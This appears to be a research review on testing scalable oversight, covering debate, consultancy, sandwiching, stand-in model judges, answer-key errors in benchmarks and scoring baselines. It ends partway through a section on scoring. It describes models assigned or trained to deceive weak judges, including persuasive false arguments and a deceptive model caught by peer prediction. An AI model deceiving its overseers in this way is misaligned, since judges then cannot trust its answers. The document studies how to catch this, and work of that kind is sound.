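# Testing oversight by weak judges: known answers, simulated gaps between judge and model, and language models as stand-ins for people

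## Why a weak judge can only be tested on questions with known answers

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. It is needed because developers train language models to give the kinds of answers that people, or other models, rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model writing code for raters who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Training on their preferences would reward code that looks as if it works.

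An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure in which a judge, who may be a person or a model, reaches a verdict on an AI's answer, usually with help from AI systems. Researchers assume that the judge is weaker than the AI being judged.

Developers want such protocols for questions whose answers nobody can check. But to test whether a protocol works, someone has to mark the judge's verdicts right or wrong, which requires questions whose answers somebody can check. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) pointed out that if developers had a source of truth for the hard questions, they would train on it directly and not need the protocol, and that without one, they cannot measure whether the protocol found the right answer.

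The problem remains in recent work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. They had the correct answers, but in their main experiments they kept them out of the training and used them only to measure the results, because anyone who had such answers for a real task would use them instead of a judge.

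Irving and Askell's solution is to start in simple domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. Nearly all later experiments use the same approach.

### The protocols, with one example

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks an AI whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The AI wrongly answers that it is. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and doctors generally advise against it. The judge has no medical training and has to decide between "safe" and "not safe".

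In direct answering, the judge gets the question and the two possible answers and picks one without help. This is the baseline for the protocols. If the judge does no better with a protocol than with direct answering, the AI's help was of no use.

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one of the answers, and the judge can question it before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces the protocol to experiments by Michael and colleagues in 2023. It also notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in much the same position. Our judge might ask the consultant whether ibuprofen affects bleeding, and then have to decide how far to trust the reply.

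In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. The one defending "safe" says that pharmacies sell ibuprofen without a prescription. Its opponent replies that warfarin slows clotting, that ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and that the leaflet in the box warns against taking the two together. The judge could not have produced this argument but may well be able to follow it, and can check the leaflet. In a variant used in some recent experiments, one AI proposes an answer and a second criticises it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use this variant in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* to find out whether the judge's verdict would make a good training reward.

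In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) hoped that lying in a debate would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, two AIs trained to win would both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they could, and a judge could get honest answers to questions far beyond the judge's own ability.

In that original proposal, the AIs choose what to argue and may even agree, but experimenters more often assign the sides. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both arrangements in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. With assigned roles, the experimenter tells the AI which answer to defend, and a consultant is given the wrong one half the time. With open roles, the consultant, or one of the two debaters, defends the answer it would have chosen anyway. The arrangement strongly affects what a judge's score means. If a judge always accepts the consultant's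 answer, the judge will be right half the time with assigned roles and as often as the AI itself with open roles.

### Who has to know what

A test therefore needs an experimenter who knows the correct answer (which researchers call the ground truth), an AI that probably knows it, and a judge who does not.

If the experimenter is unsure whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, nobody can grade the judge's verdict. If the AIs know no pharmacology, both are guessing, and we learn about the AIs from a bad verdict but very little about debate. If the judge is a pharmacist, the judge would have reached the right verdict without the debate. The AIs only "probably" know the answer because nobody can observe what a model knows. Experimenters infer it from how often the model is right when they ask it directly, but that rate describes a set of questions, so they remain uncertain whether the model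 knows the answer to any single one.

Irving and Askell added further conditions. The false answer has to be plausible, or the honest debater wins for uninteresting reasons. The judge needs some facts to check, because two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin flip that the judge never sees. The full argument for the right answer should be too long to fit in the debate, since otherwise one side can just write out a proof. Incidental cues, such as a liar's tone of voice or slowness in replying, should not reveal who is lying. They admit that these conditions conflict. When a question has a firmly established answer, the wrong answer tends to look silly.

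Irving and Askell also ran a few informal debates with this arrangement. In one, two people who knew theoretical computer science argued over whether two classes of computational problem are probably the same. One of them was lying, and laypeople judged. The debaters could point to snippets of mathematical definitions on Wikipedia, but not to any page that settled the question. Even the layperson who sat in on the debate picked the liar. That judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't know to correct the mistake. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. They could repair the procedure because they knew who was lying. If nobody had known the answer, the first debate would have looked like a success.

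The experimenter must also keep the known answers out of the debate. In the small demonstration that accompanied the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to act as judge and then froze it before any debate. They argued that training the judge and the debaters together would be an especially bad test, because it would assume access to the truth during the game, and debate is meant to work without that access.

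### Sandwiching

The best-known version of this arrangement is called sandwiching. It comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay on aligning "narrowly superhuman" models, which outperform some group of people at a particular task, even if they do poorly at others. Cotra suggested finding a task at which a model is better than one group of people but worse than another, then looking for a way to help the first group reach the second group's judgments. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes code, and software engineers would then assess how well they did. The advantage was that researchers could start immediately, without waiting for an AI that outperforms everyone.

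One of Cotra's examples was medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on a lot of outdated research and uninformed chatter. Could people with no medical training get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or a textbook?

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the suggestion into an experimental programme with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs the task reliably. Experts then judge whether the non-experts were right to be convinced. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method and try again. The aim is a method reliable enough that the inner loop succeeds at the first attempt, because the outer loop won't be available for questions that no expert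 can answer.

Their own experiment was much simpler than this, in two ways they acknowledged. The participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it. Instead of using live experts, the researchers took multiple-choice questions from existing datasets and marked the answers against the datasets' labels.

The researchers chose two tasks. The first used MMLU, a collection of questions from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Many of these questions require specialist knowledge that the participants lacked. The second used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Any educated adult can answer these after fifteen to thirty minutes of reading, so the researchers made the task harder by allowing only five minutes. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, very weak by present standards.

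The researchers hired ten people, five for each task, and dropped one from each group for outscoring the model without help, because the test needs judges who are weaker than the model. One had scored 84 percent on the exam questions and the other 89 percent on the reading questions. Each of the remaining eight answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

Accuracy in the experiment of Bowman and colleagues, where guessing would score 25 percent:

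| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, beating the model's best score on each task by about ten points. Bowman and colleagues took this as a sign that sandwiching experiments were practical, but said that chatting to a model would not be enough to oversee more capable systems, partly because participants were overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, the answer was right only 81 percent of the time.

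Another was that the researchers had shown participants the correct answer after every question, so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Nobody has that feedback in real oversight. The feedback seems to have made little difference to the scores, which rose by an average of 0.7 percent between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But it removed what should be the hardest part of sandwiching, which is deciding without an answer key that a method is good enough to rely on.

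Another doubt is whether the participants were overseeing the model at all. On the exam questions, a person alone and the model alone got exactly the same score, which suggests that they knew different things more than it suggests a weak judge and a strong AI. As a rough calculation, suppose a participant knows 43 percent of the answers and guesses the rest, getting one in four of them right. That gives the 57 percent in the table. Now suppose the participant copies the model instead of guessing, and the model is right 57 percent of the time on those questions too. The score rises to about 76 percent, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues measured, although the participant has not caught a single mistake by the model. The same calculation for the reading task gives 72 percent, against a measured 77, so the participants may have been doing something more there. These estimates are probably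 too high, because the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. Still, someone with no skill at oversight could easily gain ten points by copying the model.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reached a similar suspicion from the data. They reanalysed the answers to the exam questions and found that participants who exchanged more than one turn with the model were significantly less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which participants answer when they know and defer to the model when they don't. The gain from that strategy shrinks as models come to know everything their judges know. In their own two studies, with people judging answers from a version of GPT-4, the simple protocols they tried showed no overall advantage. They also point to a meta-analysis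 of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination tended to beat both the people and the AI when the people were better than the AI, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, which is the case oversight is for.

### Replacing the person with a model

Sandwiching with people is slow. Each protocol needs a pilot and then revision, a single question can occupy a participant for many minutes, and an experiment large enough to give a clear result usually takes weeks to set up. Researchers soon asked whether a language model could take the non-expert's place. The substitute has to be worse at the task than the AI it judges, so researchers pick a smaller model or handicap a good one, for instance by showing it only part of a long text. This is artificial sandwiching, and the model that replaces the non-expert is a stand-in judge.

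Kenton and colleagues said they used stand-in judges in 2024 to reduce cost and iterate faster. Stand-in judges also make much larger experiments practical. Bowman and colleagues had eight usable participants and two tasks, while Kenton and colleagues covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, under several protocols and with several judges, for a total of about five million calls to language models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of judge and analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. A researcher can try a new protocol on stand-in judges in an afternoon, then test it with people only if it does well.

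When a small model replaces a person as the judge of a larger model of the same sort, it is not obvious that the two have different goals. If the models differ only in ability, the small one's best policy is to ask the large one for the answer and repeat it, and an experiment that rewards this tests deference. Experimenters therefore create a conflict by telling the consultant, or one of the debaters, to defend the wrong answer, so that a judge who believes whatever the AI says does badly. Debate and consultancy dominate these experiments partly because both include a source of misleading arguments. The drawback is that the model is deceiving on instruction, after training that has mostly pushed it towards honesty.

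### From the test to the real case

Using the result of such a test requires two inferences that go beyond what it measured. The first is from questions with known answers to questions without them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and agree about it, from hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment errs in systematic ways. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model is a fuzzy task of this kind. Since nobody can score performance on it directly, someone has to predict that performance from results on easier tasks, and nobody can check the prediction.

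This step may fail because the test questions come with evidence that questions without known answers may lack. People know the test answers because something settled them, such as a proof, a clinical trial or a line in a story, and an honest debater can point the judge to it. Kenton and colleagues say of their 2026 results that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one in subjective fields than in mathematics.

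Irving and Askell distinguish the ability to judge arguments from knowledge of a subject. Expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, but skill at weighing arguments might. Researchers can at least partly test this by checking whether judges who do well in one field with known answers also do well in another. But they can't run this check in a field without known answers, and the check assumes that there is a truth to find. AISI explicitly makes this assumption in its agenda, taking the quality of an AI's output to be knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it right away.

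The other inference is from the simulated judge to the real one. A participant given five minutes to read a story represents a person who has unlimited time but faces an AI that thinks better than any human. The experimenter can remove the participant's handicap by extending the time limit, but nobody can remove the real judge's handicap. If a language model stands in for the participant, the experimenter must also generalize from a model to a person. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and the model it judged had similar architectures and training data, so the gap between people and a superhuman AI could produce quite different failures. They also reply that developers may well use last year's model to judge this year's, in which case the real judge is a weaker model and the test is more realistic than it seems. How much the substitution of models for people matters depends on whether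 both respond to a protocol in the same way, and Carro and colleagues found that they often do not. Debate made their human judges more accurate, but most of their weaker language models showed no comparable improvement.

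## Where the known answers come from

In most experiments on oversight, the answer key comes from a benchmark, a set of questions and answers that researchers built to compare AI models. Either people settle the answers or a program checks them. A few experimenters instead treat a strong model's verdict as the truth, or use detective stories, where the author has decided who committed the crime. Each method has its own errors, and an experimenter who overlooks them may blame the judge for a mistake in the key.

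### Questions that people write and check

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers for the QuALITY reading test, most with a background in literature or teaching, who read each text in full and wrote ten four-option questions about it. For each question, three or five other people then read the whole text without a time limit, picked an answer, and said whether the question had a single best one. Another five answered with only 40 seconds to search the text.

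The answer key is the majority choice of the question's writer and the careful readers. Pang and colleagues discarded questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous, which left 6,737 of 7,620. About half of these form a "hard" subset of questions that most of the hurried readers answered incorrectly.

Such a key shows that careful readers agree. For questions about a story, this is good evidence that the key is right, since attentive readers can hardly all miss the right answer. But the readers earned a bonus for matching the majority, which gave them a reason to pick the answer they expected others to pick. The 93.5 percent that Bowman and colleagues gave for experts is how often the majority vote of three new readers matched the key on a sample of 367 questions. On the hard questions, the vote matched the key only 89.1 percent of the time. Experimenters prefer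 hard questions because a judge cannot answer them by skimming, so they tend to use the half with the less reliable key.

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. The judge can read everything and still not know the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the validation figures. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent not counting errors they spotted in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and had unrestricted use of the web.

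Many researchers use only the "Diamond" subset, 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. This selection exaggerates the gap between the two groups. The validators score 100 percent on Diamond because the questions were selected that way, and some of the non-experts who failed were unlucky. New experts would score lower, and new non-experts would probably score somewhat higher.

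A GPQA key is an answer that specialists reach independently, and hardly anyone else can check it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical search for wrong keys, which flags a question when the strongest models agree on an answer that differs from the key. It flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it covered. But a question with a correct key and a tempting wrong option produces the same pattern when weak models guess at random and stronger ones choose that option. The auditors lacked the expertise to tell the two cases apart, so they treated all the GPQA keys as correct.

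Less thorough validation can produce much worse answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a newer collection of very hard academic questions. Its reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. The research organisation FutureHouse compared the exam's biology and chemistry questions with the published literature and found that about 29 percent had incorrect or misleading answers, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

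### Answers that a program can check

The usual check for code is a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output. Passing shows that the program works on those inputs. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes a coding benchmark, created by olympiad medallists, whose public tests passed some incorrect programs, although the competition site Codeforces had stronger tests for the same kind of problem. Tests can also fail a correct program, for example by requiring a detail that the task description left out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken.

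Mathematics benchmarks usually ask for a number or formula, and a program compares the response with a reference answer. The reference may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or the comparison may fail for trivial reasons. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a program that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00".

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 avoid that last problem. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every cell of the result has to match the known answer. Two grids are either identical or not, but a match doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule, and a different rule might fit the examples equally well.

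Machine-checked proofs are the strongest labels available. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, but it can't check whether the statement in Lean is the one the mathematician had in mind. Nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 open problems for AI systems to prove or disprove in Lean. If a system succeeds, experimenters have a certified answer to a question that no expert could have answered, which is closer than any exam question to the situations where oversight is really needed. So far, this method has yielded very few such questions. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 percent) with a budget of $300 per problem.

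Apart from proof checkers, all these programs check only the result, and a model can get the right result from bad reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, looking for cases in which a model used guessing, search or recall at the step it should have derived. A panel of models, calibrated on 300 solutions labelled by specialists, found such shortcuts in 8 to 44 percent of the answers marked correct, depending on which model wrote the solution. The true rates are probably higher, because the panel caught only 61 percent of the shortcuts that the specialists had identified. Shortcuts were much rarer on easy problems.

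Some shortcuts are logically sound. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a problem asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated the size of the primes, tried the numbers nearby, and multiplied until the product matched. They count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. Still, a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the multiplication proves that the answer is right, and a judge should accept it. A judge should not accept an argument based on a formula that the model guessed and checked against one case, even if the formula is correct. But an experimenter who has only final answers would mark the judge wrong for rejecting that argument and right for believing it.

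### Solutions whose errors experts have located

If half of the solutions in a test are flawed, a judge who calls solutions flawed at random will be right about half the time, but will seldom name the faulty step. To distinguish this judge from one who finds the errors, the experimenter has to know where each argument goes wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions for this purpose, with expert notes on the errors.

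The researchers obtained the errors in several ways. For university-level theorem problems, GPT-4 inserted a mistake into a correct solution, and the researchers reviewed the result by hand. Four of the 95 corrupted solutions still reached the right answer. For GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution to each question, and specialists rewrote most of the drafts to make the errors subtler. The specialists also dropped seven of the 198 questions because they disagreed with the question writers' answers. For code, GPT-4 introduced a bug, which test cases confirmed, and then wrote arguments for and against the program. Programmers found faults in half of the arguments that reached the right verdict.

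The fifth dataset, CELS, contains 452 arguments written by models about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. At least two specialists checked every sentence, and they often disagreed. In the surgical arguments, both specialists objected to 598 sentences, and only one objected to another 479.

It can be difficult to establish the correct answers to medical questions. Recchia and colleagues chose 319 exam questions, 80 percent of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the official answer key. Two clinicians answered each question without seeing the key, typically taking about half an hour. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. The clinicians or the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ, so the researchers set these questions aside.

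Selecting questions that a model gets "wrong" also raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose that 5 percent of the keys in a large collection are wrong and that the model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly. The model will be marked wrong on about 19 percent of the questions because of its own errors, and on nearly all of the 5 percent that have wrong keys. About one in five of the questions it appears to have missed will therefore have a wrong key.

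In a later version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models could find the errors. The table shows the share of flawed items in which the best model identified the error in the reference notes, and the share in which a human expert or small group of experts did.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about code | 77% | 60% |
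| Arguments about code, right verdict but faulty reasoning | 40% | 26% |
| Law (CELS) | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban (CELS) | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery (CELS) | 82% | 85% |

The experts' low scores may understate their ability to find errors, because two programmers may notice different real faults in the same argument and the score counts only the one in the notes. A language model also decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Even so, the results show that detecting a flaw and locating it are different abilities. On the GPQA solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at saying what the flaw was. In an experiment that recorded only verdicts, they would look like equally good judges. Recchia and colleagues caution that errors inserted on request may differ from the errors of a model that has learned to deceive.

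### What wrong labels do to a comparison

Suppose an experiment has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and the answer key is wrong on 5 percent of them. A perfect judge will disagree with the key on those 50 questions and score 95 percent. A judge who scores higher, say 98 percent, must have given some of the same wrong answers that are in the key.

The effect on comparisons depends on which questions have the wrong keys. If the errors are unrelated to what the judges find difficult, they do little harm. With two-choice questions and 5% of the keys wrong, a judge whose true accuracy is *a* will score 0.05 + 0.9*a*, so a real difference of ten points between two protocols appears as nine.

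But errors in a key often come from the same misunderstanding that misleads the judge. Say that under one protocol the judge gets all 1,000 questions right, and therefore scores 950. Under another, the judge gets 100 wrong, including the 50 with bad keys. The key rewards those 50 mistakes and penalises the other 50, and the score is again 950. The noise has hidden a real difference of ten points, which is the most that 5 percent of wrong labels can hide. In general, with a share *e* of wrong labels, the measured difference between protocols A and B is

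measured difference = true difference − 2*e*(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>)

where *x* is the share of the mislabelled questions on which the judge is actually right. A protocol that frees judges from a common misconception loses by this, because its judges are right where the key is wrong.

Experimenters may also be badly mistaken about *e*. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before the benchmark was first used, and Epoch AI once estimated from second reviews of a sample that about one problem in twenty contained an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42 percent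 of the problems.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. GPT-4 scored 39 percent on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark appeared. By September 2026, the top score on the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, was 95.45 percent, and the company had stopped running the benchmark on new models. The same month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 98 percent on Tier 4, the research-level part of FrontierMath. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had scored 38 percent before the corrections.

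Saturation is less of a problem for oversight tests than for comparisons between models, because the AI that the judge oversees is supposed to know the answers. The useful range of an oversight test runs from the judge's accuracy without help to the highest accuracy that the labels can establish. On GPQA Diamond, the lower end for a human non-expert is still somewhere near 34 percent, and AI progress will not change that. The upper end is about 96 percent, if the seven questions that specialists disputed have wrong keys. A model that scores 95 percent has roughly reached that limit. When it disagrees with the key, nobody can assume that the model is wrong, and the experts who could once have settled the disagreement may know less than the model does.

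When small models stand in for human judges, the minimum difficulty of usable questions rises too, because small models learn the answers. Experimenters can respond by using older models. Recchia and colleagues found that on several of their tasks Llama 3.3 70B did clearly worse than a second model, which in turn did worse than the best model or the experts, so the three levels can serve as judge, AI and answer key. Raising the maximum difficulty is harder. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that benchmark builders must now give up at least one of four properties: questions that are text-only, quick to do, easy to grade and within the reach of human experts. Easy grading is the hardest of these to give up in oversight tests.

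Contamination means that a model saw the test material during training. A debater that has memorised an answer may be unable to explain it, and a stand-in judge that has memorised it can answer without the debate. Many QuALITY stories are old science fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so a model may be able to recall a story even when the experimenter hides the text.

One way to check is to keep some questions secret and compare scores. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to most of the problems and solutions, and Epoch AI holds back the rest. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the accessible problems in the lower tiers and 42 percent of the held-back ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the accessible problems and 55 percent of the held-back ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.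 Tier 4 had only 48 problems at the time, so the comparison there could reveal only massive contamination.

### Working without a full answer

Even when no expert can answer a question, several may be able to rule out wrong answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

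Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The experimenter picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. A yes gives an ordinary label. A no rules out one option, and the experimenter records whether the model had chosen it. A model that is right never chooses an option that has been correctly ruled out. A model that is wrong does so once in *K* − 1 times, because the specialist was picked at random. So if *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoids the excluded option, its estimated accuracy is

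*Â* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If each question has four options and a model avoids the excluded one 90 percent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent.

The estimate is right on average, but it needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many labels to be as precise as an estimate from ordinary labels, where *A* is the true accuracy. That is about four times as many in the example, and 71 times as many for a model that gets 20 percent right with sixteen options. On GPQA, 120 exclusions gave an estimate of 59.2 percent for a small OpenAI model, against 59.5 percent with the full key, but the standard deviation was more than nine points. Combining the exclusions with any available ordinary labels gives less variable estimates.

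Yin and colleagues made their exclusions from known answers, so their test did not include the mistakes that real specialists might make. The formula multiplies such mistakes. If 5 percent of the exclusions ruled out the correct answer, a perfect model choosing among four options would appear to be 85 percent accurate. Researchers could also use the formula to score a judge's verdicts, but only where the judge chooses among three or more answers, because anyone who can rule out one of two answers already knows the other is right.

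Peer prediction needs no labels. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a third model, which may be very weak, predict other models' answers. The score is log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer), summed over the other models.

The idea is that people who know more can predict the answers of people who know less, but not the reverse. In a talk, Qiu and colleagues used a puzzle about how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around another with three times its radius. Most people say three, but the answer is four, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while someone who says three will not expect others to say four. The puzzle appeared in 1982 on the SAT, the American college admission test, and its writer had the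 wrong answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no model gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives the models a higher reward. The proof assumes that all the models have the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Real models don't share all their beliefs, but the result still holds approximately if the group is large and varied enough, though it does not cover models that lie together.

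Researchers trained a model to deceive, then restored most of its accuracy using a training signal from a predictor with 135 million parameters, one-sixtieth of the model's size. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models five to twenty times their size. But when two of the four models answering were deceptive, a predictor with 7 billion parameters scored the deceptive models higher than the honest ones, while a much smaller predictor was harder to fool.

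Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the predictor by trying several on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some known answers. It worked best in the subjects where answers are easiest to check by other means. The correlation across topics between its scores and true accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

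## Choosing the baseline and the score

An experimenter with an answer key and a set of verdicts still has to choose a baseline to compare the verdicts with and a way to score them. These choices can make the same judge look useful or useless.

Take a consultancy in which the judge accepts the consultant's answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the answer is right. If the experimenter picks the consultant's side at random, the judge's accuracy is

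0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50 percent

If the consultant picks its own side, and picks the right one 90 percent of the time, the accuracy is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent

The judge treated true and false answers alike in both cases, and the extra 24 points come entirely from the consultant's choice of side. The 74 percent is therefore not evidence that the judge learned anything from the consultant's arguments.

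In general, suppose the consultant defends the right answer in a share *q* of cases, and the judge accepts right answers at a rate *a* and wrong ones at a rate *b*. Then

accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

When the consultant's side is assigned at random, *q* is one half and the formula reduces to ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2. Accuracy then depends only on *a* − *b*, known as Youden's J, which measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. When the consultant chooses its side, the judge can score higher just by being more trusting.

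### What to compare a protocol with

Direct answering is the simplest baseline, but it is weak when the experimenter has hidden information from the judge. A judge who hasn't seen the story that a question is about can do little better than guess. Almost any protocol that shows the judge a few relevant quotations will beat that, even if the AI's arguments add nothing to the quotations. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues therefore added a second baseline for reading tasks, in which the judge answers with the full text. Judges who saw a debate did better than judges who answered without the text, but not better than those who had it.

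The problem is less obvious when nothing is hidden from the judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that a protocol may also let the judge benefit from the AI's greater intelligence, and that it is unclear how to adjust a score for that.

One remedy is to add the parts of a protocol one at a time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge model first solves the task alone, which mainly shows how hard the task is. It then assesses a stronger model's answer, first without any supporting argument, then with a defence, and finally with both a defence and a critic's response. The difference between the last two conditions shows what the critic contributed. A critic also uses extra computation, so Elasky and colleagues ran preliminary tests in which a second consultant replaced the critic.

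Many debate experiments have used consultancy with random sides as the baseline. This baseline is weak because half the time the judge hears only the case for the false answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had people judge questions about stories they could not read. The judges were wrong in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates. The researchers found that in 74 percent of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to supply that evidence. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that beating this baseline shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

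Fabien Roger proposed a stronger baseline in *Open consultancy* (2024). Developers would train the consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and adopt its choice as the answer. If the truth is easier to argue for, even a deceptive consultant would learn to defend it. Roger describes a case where this beats debate. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions are so erratic that the true side wins barely more than half of all debates. A consultant that cannot predict those reactions does best by defending the truth every time, so its choices are always right. Roger admits that the assumptions are somewhat unrealistic, including the assumption that an argument remains just as convincing when the judge sees the opposing argument next to it.

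Two researchers objected in replies to the essay. One, who had used random sides in earlier experiments, said nobody meant them as a way of getting answers in practice. Random sides prevent a judge from scoring well by deferring to the consultant, and starting every protocol from 50 percent makes it easier to see how much information the judge gained. This researcher thought open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the AI also chooses its answer.

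The other objected that the truth may have no advantage when the judge hears only one side. An expert can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one. Comparing the two arguments exposes the mistake. If the false argument is more convincing, a consultant trained to convince will always choose it, while assigning sides at random would at least give the judge an even chance of being right. Roger replied that how often this happens is an empirical question, and accepted that random sides are useful to researchers trying to get debate to work.

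The right baseline therefore depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Random sides are better for measuring whether a judge can tell true answers from false ones. Open roles are closer to how people would use an AI, but the experimenter then has to compare the judge's accuracy with the AI's own. In the opening example, the judge's accuracy of 74 percent was well below the consultant's 90 percent.

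Most open-role experiments also leave out the training that Roger's argument depends on. In an online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results, a commenter pointed out that such experiments do not show whether a model trained to convince would still do best by arguing for what it believes.

### Scoring the AI's incentive to be truthful

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest scoring a protocol by how much an AI gains from telling the truth. They run the protocol twice on each question, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. The agent score difference is

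log p(true) − log p(false)

where each term is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the AI argued for. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1.

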